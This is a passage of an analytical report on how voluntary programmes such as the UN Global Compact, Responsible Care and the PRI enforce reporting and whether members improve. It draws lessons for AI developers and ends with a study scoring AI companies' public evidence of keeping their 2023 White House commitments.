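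Replying publicly can lead a company to behave better. In 2005, the centre asked the jeweller Tiffany about gems it imported from Burma through a loophole in US law. Tiffany replied that it would continue because the imports were legal. NGOs put pressure on Tiffany over the reply, and two days after the reply was published, the company announced that it would stop the imports. But Thrall counted any public reply, including a flat denial, and did not measure how often companies fixed the problem.

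Thrall suggests that members respond more often because membership makes responding less risky. A company can point to its UN commitment and present the alleged abuse as a lapse from otherwise responsible conduct. Members often mentioned the UN in their replies even when it had nothing to do with the allegation. Thrall sees the higher response rate as the opposite of what bluewashing would produce, but it could equally be a more sophisticated form of bluewashing, since a company that joined to protect its reputation would have good reason to answer its critics.

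The main evidence that companies do less harm after joining the Compact comes from Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*. They tracked negative incidents at companies around the world from 2007 to 2015, using data from the firm RepRisk. Privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining, while publicly traded ones did not. These results are compatible with those of Berliner and Prakash, who studied only publicly traded companies.

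Kosdrosky (2017), in *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility*, summarised an earlier version of Li and Wu's research, which covered 6,420 companies that had joined. The summary gave the reduction at private companies as "6.3 percent per month". Taken literally, that rate would halve incidents in under a year, so the figure more likely means that the monthly level was 6.3% lower. Publicly traded companies with well-known consumer brands also did better than other public companies.

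RepRisk finds incidents by screening media, regulatory and commercial documents, so its data omit harms that nobody reports. Private companies may be better at keeping problems quiet, but this would explain a fall in recorded incidents only if they became even better at it after joining. Li and Wu concluded from their tests that neither differences in media exposure nor differences in which companies chose to join could explain their result. Their study is therefore more informative about harm than a count of policies or reports, and it is an exception to the generally discouraging evidence.

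### The Compact as a place to learn

Critics complained that the UN Global Compact did not make companies behave. John Ruggie, who helped design it as an adviser to Kofi Annan, replied in *The Theory and Practice of Learning Networks* (2002) that its core was a "learning forum". Companies would submit accounts of what they had tried, then discuss them with unions, NGOs and UN agencies until the participants agreed on what counted as good practice. The founders hoped that good practices would gradually drive out bad ones.

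Ruggie gave practical reasons for not proposing a binding code with inspections. He said the chance that the UN General Assembly would adopt a meaningful code "approximates zero", and that business would have united against it. The UN also lacked the staff to carry out inspections. One Hong Kong firm employed about 250 technicians to check the production of $1 billion of goods for US retailers. At that ratio, checking all US consumer imports would take 55,000 technicians, more than the UN and all its agencies employed worldwide.

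Nobody agreed on exactly what some of the Compact's principles required, such as how far a company must go to avoid complicity in human rights abuses, and Ruggie also thought that learning from experience could help settle this. AI developers could make a similar argument about safety, since experts still disagree about how much testing is enough. But Ruggie acknowledged that a company the Compact recognised for good practice might be doing something bad elsewhere, and that a learning model had no direct leverage over "determined laggards".

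Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, made a related argument in a 2010 interview that Berliner and Prakash quote. He called the Compact a "platform for dialogue, learning and partnership", and said that entry was deliberately easy so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. This reasonably answers the objection that members have more concerns than other companies when they join, but companies that joined to learn should then improve.

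Haack and Scherer, in *Why Sparing the Rod does not Spoil the Child*, argue that strict rules could drive away the companies that most need to improve. They suggest that a lenient programme might work because companies feel pressure to keep their public promises, which they call "moral entrapment", and because members compete for approval. They see a gap between promise and performance as a necessary stage. That may be right, but unless someone says how long the stage should last, bad conduct can't count as evidence against the theory.

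The learning defence makes testable predictions. Companies should do less harm the longer they have been members, even if little changes in the first year or two. Berliner and Prakash's data are poorly suited to testing this because they end in 2010 and include firms that joined as late as 2009. Companies that take part in working groups should improve more than those that only file a COP. A practice that one member describes should spread to other members before it reaches similar non-members. If competition for approval matters, members should improve most in industries where many of their rivals have also joined.

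A study of whether companies that report behave better should measure harm directly, for example through emissions or workplace injuries. A company that learns to look for problems may find and disclose more of them, so its ratings could fall even as its conduct improves. Researchers could also study companies that joined for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Elliott and Ko, in *My Club Runneth Over*, found that large US companies became more likely to join after April 2019, when membership began to count towards inclusion in a stock index.

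The evidence for learning is thin so far. Haack and Scherer write that members implement the principles better over time, but they cite the Compact's own publication for this. They also mention reports that Haack analysed as a consultant, which they say increasingly discuss the difficulties of implementation.

Li and Wu's result for private companies is more promising, and they point to conflicts between shareholders and everyone else to explain it. Li told Kosdrosky that the head of a private company can choose to accept lower profits, giving the example of the clothing company Patagonia and organic cotton. A public company has to justify the expense to its shareholders. Consumer brands also fit this explanation, because their customers may punish them for bad behaviour. Learning is a less natural explanation, since managers of public companies can attend the same meetings and read the same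 guidance as managers of private ones. If Li and Wu are right, many of the companies that failed to improve already knew what to do but had too little reason to pay for it.

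## Removing companies that do not report

The Global Compact treats removal for breaking its principles as a last resort, but it has removed thousands of members for failing to report. It does not monitor how members perform. Instead, it bases the penalty on missed deadlines, which its staff can spot without investigating anyone.

### From a missed deadline to removal

The Compact introduced its rules on removal, the Integrity Measures, in 2004. The first reporting deadline, 30 June 2005, applied to the 977 participants that had been members for at least two years. Only 367 of them (38%) reported, according to UN News' *Global Compact members disclose actions supporting good corporate citizenship* (2005). Of the 73 companies in the Financial Times Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest companies, 98% reported, compared with about a third of the others.

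Under the early rules, the Compact's website listed a company that missed one deadline as "non-communicating". If the company missed the next deadline too, the Compact relabelled it "inactive", and after another year removed it, according to the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008). Inactive companies could not attend Compact events or use its name and logo. Until it was removed, a company could clear its label and any restrictions by filing a single COP.

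A new member could once go four years without filing a COP: two before its first was due, one as non-communicating and one as inactive. The Compact abolished the inactive stage in late 2009 and began removing companies after one year as non-communicating.

All business members now share one calendar. The UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026) gives the 2026 submission period as 1 April to 31 July. Companies that miss it become non-communicating on 1 August and have until 31 December to file late. On 1 January 2027, the Compact removes those that still have not filed. New members first file in the calendar year after they join, so a company that joined in January 2026 could stay until January 2028 without reporting. That is about half as long as the original rules allowed.

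During the five-month grace period, a non-communicating company cannot use the Compact's online academy, attend some of its events, or sign up for its training programmes or peer learning groups, according to the UN Global Compact's *What does 'Non-communicating' status mean?*. Companies already enrolled in a programme may finish it. If the Compact is mainly a place to learn, as Ruggie argued, this is an odd punishment because it restricts learning for the members that may need it most.

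A removed company loses its formal relationships with the Compact and the right to use its name and logo, and the website lists the company as delisted, with the reason. To rejoin, its chief executive must write to the UN Secretary-General explaining why the company was removed and what it has done about it, according to the UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, which also sets out the rules for businesses. The company must also submit a valid COP and undergo a due diligence review, and the Compact may ask it to settle unpaid fees. In 2010, a company needed only a new letter of commitment and a COP to rejoin.

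The handbook sets no waiting period for companies removed for not reporting, but it generally recommends at least three years for those removed after a court finding or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2024), the COP that a company submits to rejoin does not appear on its public profile, so outsiders cannot see it unless the company submits it again after readmission.

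### How many members the Compact has removed

Adding up the early figures would probably count some companies twice. In October 2006 the UN Global Compact declared 335 companies inactive and announced this as a delisting (*Global Compact Delists 335 Companies*, 2006). Another 203 followed on 1 January 2007 (UN Global Compact, 2006). But the Compact later dated the first use of its delisting policy to January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, probably including some from the earlier announcements. 3BL Media reported that most of the original 335 were relatively small businesses from developing countries, although Air India was also among them.

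The total number of companies removed passed 1,000 in October 2009, according to the UN Global Compact (2009). Over the next three months the Compact removed 859 more. The UN Global Compact's *859 Companies Delisted for Failure to Communicate on Progress* (2010) attributes this surge to the end of the inactive stage. This rule change caused removals to happen earlier than they otherwise would have.

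Another rule change then temporarily reduced the number of removals. In March 2010 the Compact's board was concerned that a disproportionate number of the companies removed came from outside the OECD and the G20. It suspended removals outside those groups for the rest of the year and reinstated 347 companies, according to the UN Global Compact's *Global Compact Board Addresses Delistings, Calls for Review of COP Procedures* (2010). When the suspension ended, the Compact expelled more than 200 companies, according to its *Number of Expelled Companies Reaches 2,000 as Global Compact Strengthens Disclosure Framework* (2011).

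The UN Global Compact (2015) reported expelling 657 companies in 2014. *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* (Rasche, 2015) reported that removals exceeded new members in January, September and October of 2015. In October, 130 companies were removed and 116 joined. Over the first ten months of that year, 1,072 companies joined and 984 were removed.

Non-business members, such as NGOs and business associations, must file their own report every two years under a policy dating from October 2013. In November 2016, the first large group to miss the deadline disappeared from the count of active non-business members, which fell from 5,332 to 2,983. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, concluded that the Compact had expelled them and complained that its news pages had not mentioned the expulsions. The complaint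 is fair, since the Compact had publicised its removals of companies for years.

The running totals below come from the Compact's announcements and its public list of delisted participants, except for the 2015 and 2016 figures, which are from Rasche. The 2012 figure is from UN Global Compact (2012).

| Date | Total removed | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 630 | Businesses |
| October 2009 | 1,004 | Businesses |
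| January 2010 | 1,840 | Businesses |
| January 2011 | 2,048 | Businesses |
| February 2012 | 3,123 | Businesses, counted "since 2005" |
| October 2015 | More than 5,800 | Businesses |
| November 2016 | 7,500 | Businesses |
| August 2024 | 16,095 | Businesses and non-business members |
| June 2026 | 20,671 | Businesses and non-business members |

The last two totals are also hard to compare. In August 2024 the heading of the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* list described everyone on it as removed for failing to report. By 2026 the Compact described the same list as covering all the reasons in its delisting policy, including voluntary withdrawal, mergers, and parent companies taking over their subsidiaries' membership. The Compact's *Business application handbook* adds unpaid fees. Some of the 4,576 members added to the list between the two dates may have left for reasons unrelated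 to reporting, although many entries are dated 1 January 2025, when the Compact removed companies that had missed the 2024 deadline.

The number of non-communicating members depends heavily on the month. The UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* had 4,923 entries in late August 2026, about four weeks after the deadline, and 4,694 in early September. The total can keep falling until 31 December as late reports arrive. The list gives a COP deadline for each member, and only businesses file COPs, so it appears to leave out non-business members.

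The Compact claims more than 20,000 business participants, so just under a quarter of them were overdue in late August. The overdue share was probably higher among companies that had to file, because a parent company's COP can cover its subsidiaries and companies that joined in 2026 had nothing due yet.

Counting only removals makes reporting look much more common than it is. In the second half of 2013, 4,416 participants were due to file and 2,605 companies did, according to the UN Global Compact (2014). The Compact expelled only 107 companies in that period, about 2% of those due. Some of the rest filed late, and others were still in the removal process.

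### Which companies leave

In October 2009 the Compact said that the companies it had removed were both large and small, and were spread proportionally across industries and countries. It took this as a sign that its reporting rules suited all kinds of companies equally well. Within six months its board was suspending removals in much of the world because they were not proportional.

*Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), by Rasche and co-authors, analysed all 15,853 active and delisted business participants from 2000 to 2015. It found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones, and that companies in countries with a local network were less likely to leave. In his 2015 article, Rasche suggests that small companies either lack the staff to write a report or see too little value in being associated with the UN, since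 their local customers already know them.

The study also found that companies that joined early were less likely to leave than those that joined late. This result needs more caution, because *What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2018), a conference paper with the same number of companies, reported the opposite. The results may differ because early members had many more years in which to be removed. In an invented example, early members have a 5% chance of removal each year and late members have a 10% chance. About 51% of the early members would be gone after 14 years, but only 27% of the late members would be gone after three. A researcher who counted how many companies ever left would find more departures among early members, even though their annual rate was lower.

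*Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* (Knudsen, 2011) also found that small firms were more likely to be delisted, and that a company's country mattered even after accounting for size and industry. Companies from countries with well-functioning governance institutions were less likely to be delisted. Countries whose companies invested heavily abroad, relative to population, also had a lower share of delisted firms, though this link was weaker.

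Larsen (2015) reports in *The delisting dilemma* that more than 13,000 companies had joined by the end of 2014 but only 8,300 were still active, so more than a third had left.

A missing COP is therefore partly a sign that a company is small or based somewhere with weak institutions. The Compact acknowledged in 2006 that a company that fails to report may still be implementing the principles. Large companies have less excuse for not reporting, since nearly all the largest members met the first deadline. Frontier AI developers are more like those companies than like a ten-person firm with nobody to write the report.

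### Whether the penalty made companies report

Investors seem to have noticed the non-communicating label. In *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, an event study, Amer found that abnormal returns averaged −1.6% in total over the five trading days around a company's failure to report. An abnormal return is the difference between a share's actual return and what it would probably have been without the event, which researchers usually estimate from the share's past relationship with the market.

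For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of that size would wipe out $160 million, far more than it costs to write a COP. If managers expected such a loss, hardly any listed company would miss the deadline through laziness.

The study covers only companies with traded shares, but most of the companies that the Compact removes are small or medium-sized and have no share price. The average also does not show that the label caused the loss, because a company in financial trouble might neglect its COP and lose value in the same week for the same reason. A five-day window is too short to show whether the price later recovered.

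Other event studies make the size of the effect more puzzling. *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles* (Borisova and Rockinger, 2016) found that share prices fell significantly on the day a company's irresponsible behaviour was announced. The fall lasted in cases of pollution, bribery and complicity in abuses, but not in cases of child labour, forced labour or discrimination. *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (Engelen, 2025) found that accusations of human rights violations had no stock market effect.

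Investors might reasonably react more strongly to a missed report than to an accusation of forced labour, because they could see the missed report as a sign of disorganised management, while the accusation could turn out to be false. The result is still surprising, though, and needs replication before anyone relies on the figure of 1.6%.

Some investors also put pressure on companies directly. In January 2008, a group led by Morley Fund Management wrote to 78 listed companies to warn them that they were breaking their pledge to report. The Compact's database listed 904 companies as overdue at the time (Mackintosh, 2008, *Companies warned on social reports*), so the letters reached fewer than one in ten. The investors, all signatories to the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, repeated the exercise every year until at least 2012 and also wrote to companies with good reports to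 praise them.

About a third of the companies criticised in 2008 later filed reports. In January 2009, 38 investors wrote to the chief executives of 130 companies, praising 25 of the companies and criticising the other 105 for not reporting (UN Global Compact, 2009). Fifty of those 105 (47.6%) later filed, including Gap, LVMH and the mining company BHP Billiton (UN Global Compact, *Investors Step Up Pressure on Corporate Responsibility Reporting*, 2010).

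Steve Waygood of Aviva Investors, one of the organisers, expected an even better response in 2010. But the UN Global Compact's *Investors Representing US$3 Trillion Show Support for the Global Compact* (2012) reports an average response rate of 40.1% for 2008 to 2011. If that is a simple average of the four annual rates, the rates for 2010 and 2011 averaged about 40%, so the response had stopped improving.

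The investors had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these companies would have filed anyway. Late filing is common, and the non-communicating list shrank by 229 companies between late August and early September 2026. The companies that got letters were also large and listed, the kind most likely to report. The investors could have measured their influence by writing to a random half of the overdue companies and comparing the two halves a year later. The letters plausibly helped, since a chief executive is more likely to read a letter from shareholders than a reminder from the Compact, but 40% is an upper limit on the share of companies the investors persuaded.

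### An empty report avoids the penalty

The letters asked for a report, and the Compact's penalty also stops as soon as a company files one. A company can therefore avoid removal by filing a report with almost no content.

Suppose a bare-minimum COP costs a company $2,000 in staff time and a thorough one costs $100,000. If removal would cost the company $10,000, it does better to file the minimum than to file nothing. Raising the cost of removal to $10 million gives it no more reason to write the thorough report, because the minimum one still prevents removal. The company will write the thorough report only if it expects some other benefit worth the extra $98,000, such as better information for its own managers.

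Such a penalty can even make filing less informative. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 270 good ones and 420 poor ones filed, so a filer had a 39% chance of being good. Suppose a penalty persuades half of the silent companies in each group to file. Then 285 good companies and 560 poor ones file, and a filer's chance of being good falls to about 34%. A silent company still has about a 10% chance of being good, but only half as many companies are silent.

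The current submission process does little to stop an empty report. According to the UN Global Compact's guide for 2026, a COP is complete once the company submits it, and it appears on the company's public profile within minutes. Companies cannot delete an uploaded file, so the guide suggests replacing one uploaded by mistake with a blank PDF. This is only a practical workaround, and the rules do require a sustainability report to give a comprehensive overview. But the guide mentions no review by staff and describes no check that would catch a company whose only report was blank.

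A company that chooses the questionnaire must answer every mandatory question, so it cannot submit an empty report. It can still answer that it has no policy or does not know a figure. Such answers may be honest and useful to outsiders, and the Compact is right not to punish companies for giving them. However, a company remains an active member if it reports on time that it has no policies at all, but loses its membership if it publishes a detailed account of its failings on its own website and never submits it to the Compact.

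The Compact's complaints procedure has a similar weakness. Under the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, the Compact asks a member facing a serious allegation to respond in writing to whoever raised it. If the company refuses to engage for two months, the Compact may label it non-communicating, and it removes the company if the silence lasts a year. A written reply counts as engagement even if the company denies everything. The Compact can remove a company for the abuse itself, but only as a last resort and usually only after the company has admitted it or a court has found it guilty. The Compact also asks everyone involved to make no public statements until the matter is resolved, so outsiders may never learn of the complaint.

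Fall and Zahran concluded in 2010 that the UN Global Compact would lack the "teeth" many people demanded unless it handled complaints more openly. The Compact rejected their whole report as "deeply flawed and inaccurate" (UN Global Compact, 2011).

Rasche proposed requiring companies to file a report before joining, as the Compact already does for companies that want to rejoin. This would keep out companies that were never going to write a report, but not those willing to write an empty one, since the Compact already accepts empty reports from its members.

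The Compact could catch the worst cases by having someone read each report, without tying membership to performance as some other programmes do. At an hour each, the 11,529 COPs it received in 2025 would occupy about seven full-time employees for a year. These employees could send back blank reports, though they could not tell whether the rest were true.

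## Stronger checks in two similar programmes

Two other voluntary programmes have tried to judge what their members do, not just whether they file reports. The US chemical industry's trade association began requiring outside audits in its Responsible Care programme in 2005. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, has set minimum standards of practice since 2018 and can remove members that do not meet them.

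### Responsible Care before the audits

Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper.

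Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where leading companies could advise or embarrass the laggards. These gatherings were close to the learning forum that Ruggie wanted the Global Compact to be.

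Researchers could test whether Responsible Care worked because US law requires plants to report their toxic emissions to a public database, whether or not they belong to the programme. The plants supply these figures themselves, but members and non-members follow the same rules. King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant that size in the same part of the industry.

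Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where annual improvement had a standard deviation of about 0.4. After King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the estimated difference grew to 0.070 but was no longer statistically significant. This estimate is imprecise because few companies joined or left during the study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 points worse to 0.01 points better, so any benefit was probably small.

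The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same decade. A member could therefore have truthfully reported a large reduction while falling behind its competitors.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that companies might join because they find pollution hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it is. They therefore predicted membership partly from the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join, but should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. This assumption fails if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, so they also tested it statistically.

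Their answer was no more favourable to the programme. An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution intensity, which is pollution relative to a plant's size. In several analyses, the intensity of members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that pollution intensity rose by 15.1% and total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in general were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The estimate changed a lot between versions, so I trust its direction more than its size.

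The main evidence in the programme's favour comes from accident data. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When members were matched with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same baseline. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

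A plausible explanation for the difference is that accidents can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Managers would then have had good reason to adopt safer practices to prevent accidents even if nobody checked.

### What the auditors changed

When Lenox's findings drew attention in 2002, Responsible Care's vice president, Terry Yosie, replied that the programme had "been significantly changed" that year (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association had replaced the old codes with a new management system, and it later required outside auditors to certify that system at every member company.

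*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how certification works. The association launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Accredited audit firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but do not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

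In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions.

The 2013 draft, which used 935 plants, shows why a careless analysis might have found a difference between members and non-members. Members' emissions fell by about 27,600 pounds more per plant than non-members' did, a result significant only at the 10% level. But members' plants emitted far more to begin with, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds. The difference disappeared when emissions were compared in proportional terms. Berliner and Prakash's results for the Global Compact were also sensitive to whether changes were measured in absolute or proportional terms.

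The draft found no clear effect, but this doesn't show that the audits did nothing. Its main proportional estimate has a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about 12% to an increase of about 26%, so a modest benefit remains possible. Members also seem to have done better in 2009 and 2010 than when certification began. This could be because audits take years to change a factory, but the deep recession around that time may also have affected members and non-members differently.

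The audits did not clearly reduce accidents either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in how likely or severe accidents were at 1,136 plants. But if membership had already prevented many accidents before 2005, the auditors had less left to improve.

The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management for which the evidence is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues describe two systematic studies in which plants certified to that standard cut their emissions more than others did. A third study found no correlation between certification and lower emissions.

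Even if members' average emissions had clearly improved, the audits might not have been the cause, because the worst polluters could have left to avoid them. Vidovic and colleagues' method cannot show whether this happened. In the draft, they excluded plants that moved in or out of the programme, and they had no membership data for 2002 to 2004, when a company wanting to avoid an audit would have left. King and Lenox counted 160 participating companies in 1996, and the Duke Chronicle reported about 100 in 2002. That drop came before the first audits, and mergers or different ways of counting could explain it.

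Someone deciding whether to trust a certificate would have little reason to care whether the audits improved companies or drove out the bad ones, because certified companies would be better either way. The difference would matter a great deal to people living near a plant whose owner had left the programme. However, the draft gives little evidence that the certificate identified clean plants. Members' plants emitted more than the others both before and after certification, although these figures do not adjust for plant size.

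### Minimum requirements for investors

The UN Global Compact and a UN environment programme launched the PRI in 2006. According to *Why Do Investment Companies Abandon Sustainability?* (Zou, 2023), it had almost 4,000 signatories by the end of 2021, which together managed more than $120 trillion. An investor can join by filling in a form and paying an annual fee, without showing any experience of responsible investment. After a grace period, it must report every year on how it takes environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors into account. Since 2013 these reports have followed a standard format, and the PRI's staff grade them.

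From 2018 to 2020, signatories also had to meet three minimum requirements: a responsible investment policy covering at least half of their assets, oversight of it by senior managers, and staff to carry it out. The PRI works with signatories that fall short and can remove them if this fails.

Many signatories ask to leave during these discussions instead of waiting for the PRI to remove them, so a count of formal removals would understate how many members left because of the requirements. Zou does not report how many signatories fell short, or how many of those improved, left or lost their membership, so the study cannot show whether the private discussions worked. It groups voluntary departures with removals for refusing to pay or report. By the end of 2021, 470 investment managers, or 11% of those that had ever joined, had left for reasons other than mergers, takeovers or closure. The reasons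 they cited most often were the fee, a lack of resources, the PRI's irrelevance and the mandatory reporting.

The prospect of writing a standard report seems to have driven some investment managers out of the PRI. When the PRI published its first draft of the format in September and October 2011, about ten more managers than usual left each month. Departures due to mergers and closures did not rise in the same way. But the PRI also made its fee compulsory in 2011, and Zou does not attribute the whole effect to reporting. Global Compact members have much less reason to leave in advance, because a COP can be nearly empty.

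Zou then compared 125 mutual fund companies that left the PRI with 1,155 that stayed. Companies left sooner if they were smaller, if they got less support from the PRI, or if their risk-adjusted returns or the ESG scores of their investments fell. Their reports also helped to predict which companies would leave. Companies were most likely to stay if they reported training staff in responsible investment, having the report checked internally, and making a specialist department head accountable for results.

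Signatories did not have to get their reports audited and knew the grading scheme in advance, so they could exaggerate and had a reason to. Their answers still predicted which companies would keep their commitment, which is a surprisingly good result for self-reporting. Answers to specific questions about who is responsible and what training takes place may be harder to fake than a general statement of support. However, the result does not show that the answers were true.

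After leaving, companies invested more in firms with ESG controversies and in "sin" industries, which Zou defines to include fossil fuels, tobacco, gambling and weapons. Their holdings in these industries rose by about 3–4% in the first year. Zou concludes that membership had constrained what they bought.

The timing makes me doubt that the PRI constrained these companies much. Their sin holdings began to rise sharply about ten months before they left, and by the month of departure were twice those of similar companies that stayed. They may equally well have changed their investment strategy first and then given up a label that no longer suited them. In either case, an outsider can learn something from a departure about where the company's money is going.

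The companies' own clients did not seem to react. Zou found no significant withdrawal of money in the year after a company left, and by the second year more was flowing in. A reputational penalty is weak if customers never hear that a company has left, and companies seldom announce it. Many still describe themselves as dedicated to sustainable investing.

### What each penalty is attached to

Each programme checks something different, which determines how a company with poor practice can stay in.

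| Programme | What a member must do to stay | Who checks | Easiest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Compact | File a COP on time | The Compact's staff check the date | File a nearly empty report |
| PRI, 2018–2020 | Report a policy, senior oversight and staff to carry it out | The PRI's staff assess the member's own report | Adopt a policy and name the people, then do little |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Report its own progress on the codes | The company itself | Claim some progress |
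| Responsible Care, since 2005 | Have its management system certified every three years | Outside auditors | Run an orderly system without cutting emissions |

The PRI's minimum requirements concern practice, but its staff judge that practice from what the signatory reports, so a signatory that lies convincingly can pass. Responsible Care auditors visit the plant and are harder to deceive, but a company that pollutes heavily can still pass honestly if its management system is well run.

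King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body that assesses its members' power stations. The institute has twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" such as the regulator. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation had reduced competition between them, so it was easier to discipline than AI developers are likely to be.

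Stronger checks take more staff than spotting late reports. Spending an hour on each of 4,000 reports would occupy two or three full-time PRI employees, not counting any discussions with signatories that fell short. The PRI charges larger signatories higher fees, but the fee is among the main reasons members give for leaving. Signatories in its top service tier talk to staff at least every quarter, while those in the lowest tier, where companies are more likely to leave, typically do so once a year.

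Responsible Care moved the checking to outside audit firms. Nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). If each audit takes two people three days, and each facility has one every three years, the whole programme would need about 11 full-time auditors. Auditing one site at each of the Global Compact's 20,000 business members would take about 180 under the same assumptions.

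Few AI developers publish safety frameworks, so finding enough auditors should be easier than deciding what they should inspect. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a procedure for testing its models has checked roughly what a Responsible Care auditor checks. The chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect that this check alone would make the models safer.

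## Two attempts to score what AI developers disclose

Researchers who want to compare AI developers rarely get the access an auditor would, so they mostly work from what developers publish. Two projects have used those documents to score companies. One scores them against promises they made to the US government. The other, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores them against a list of facts that its researchers think the public should have. The projects share two authors and much of their method, so they are not independent.

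### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
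- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- make AI-generated audio and images identifiable
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they should be used
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House collected these pledges but, unlike the Global Compact, set up no regular reporting on how companies were keeping them. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore looked for the evidence themselves.

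The commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count, nor did anything a company published after 31 December 2024.

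Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two scorers initially agreed about 76% of the time, which is not very high for yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would produce agreement half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, one of which is simply to protect children.

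The companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, compared with at least 15 months for the others.

Points awarded automatically slightly inflate the average. Eight companies got all four points for labelling audio and images because their main models produced neither. Palantir got three points for protecting weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without these 35 points and the questions they belong to, the average is about 50%.

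The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership earned a company two points, because the Forum lets members share information about risks. But members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, so those two points explain only a small part of the gap.

### What earns a point

One of the indicators on protecting weights is whether a company gives access only to staff who need it for their jobs. Under the rules for this indicator, the restriction must apply to the weights specifically, so restricting access to data or code is not enough.

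OpenAI earned the point because it had published a description of AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, and the description listed model weights among those resources. Anthropic did not earn it because its safety framework discussed access management tools as part of its security standard but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

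Anthropic may well have had the same restriction and described it less precisely, so the scores don't establish that OpenAI guarded its weights better. On the neighbouring indicator, which covers programmes for detecting insider threats, Anthropic earned the point and OpenAI did not. Anthropic's framework mentioned such a programme, while the researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI.

The scorers may not have applied the rule about weights consistently. Cohere said it limited access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed them for their role, and got no point because this did not cover weights. Google got the point, although the published justification mentions only general access controls for necessary personnel, not weights. One point makes little difference to a company's total, but it changes the score for protecting weights by 33 percentage points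 because that score has only three indicators.

### What a zero means

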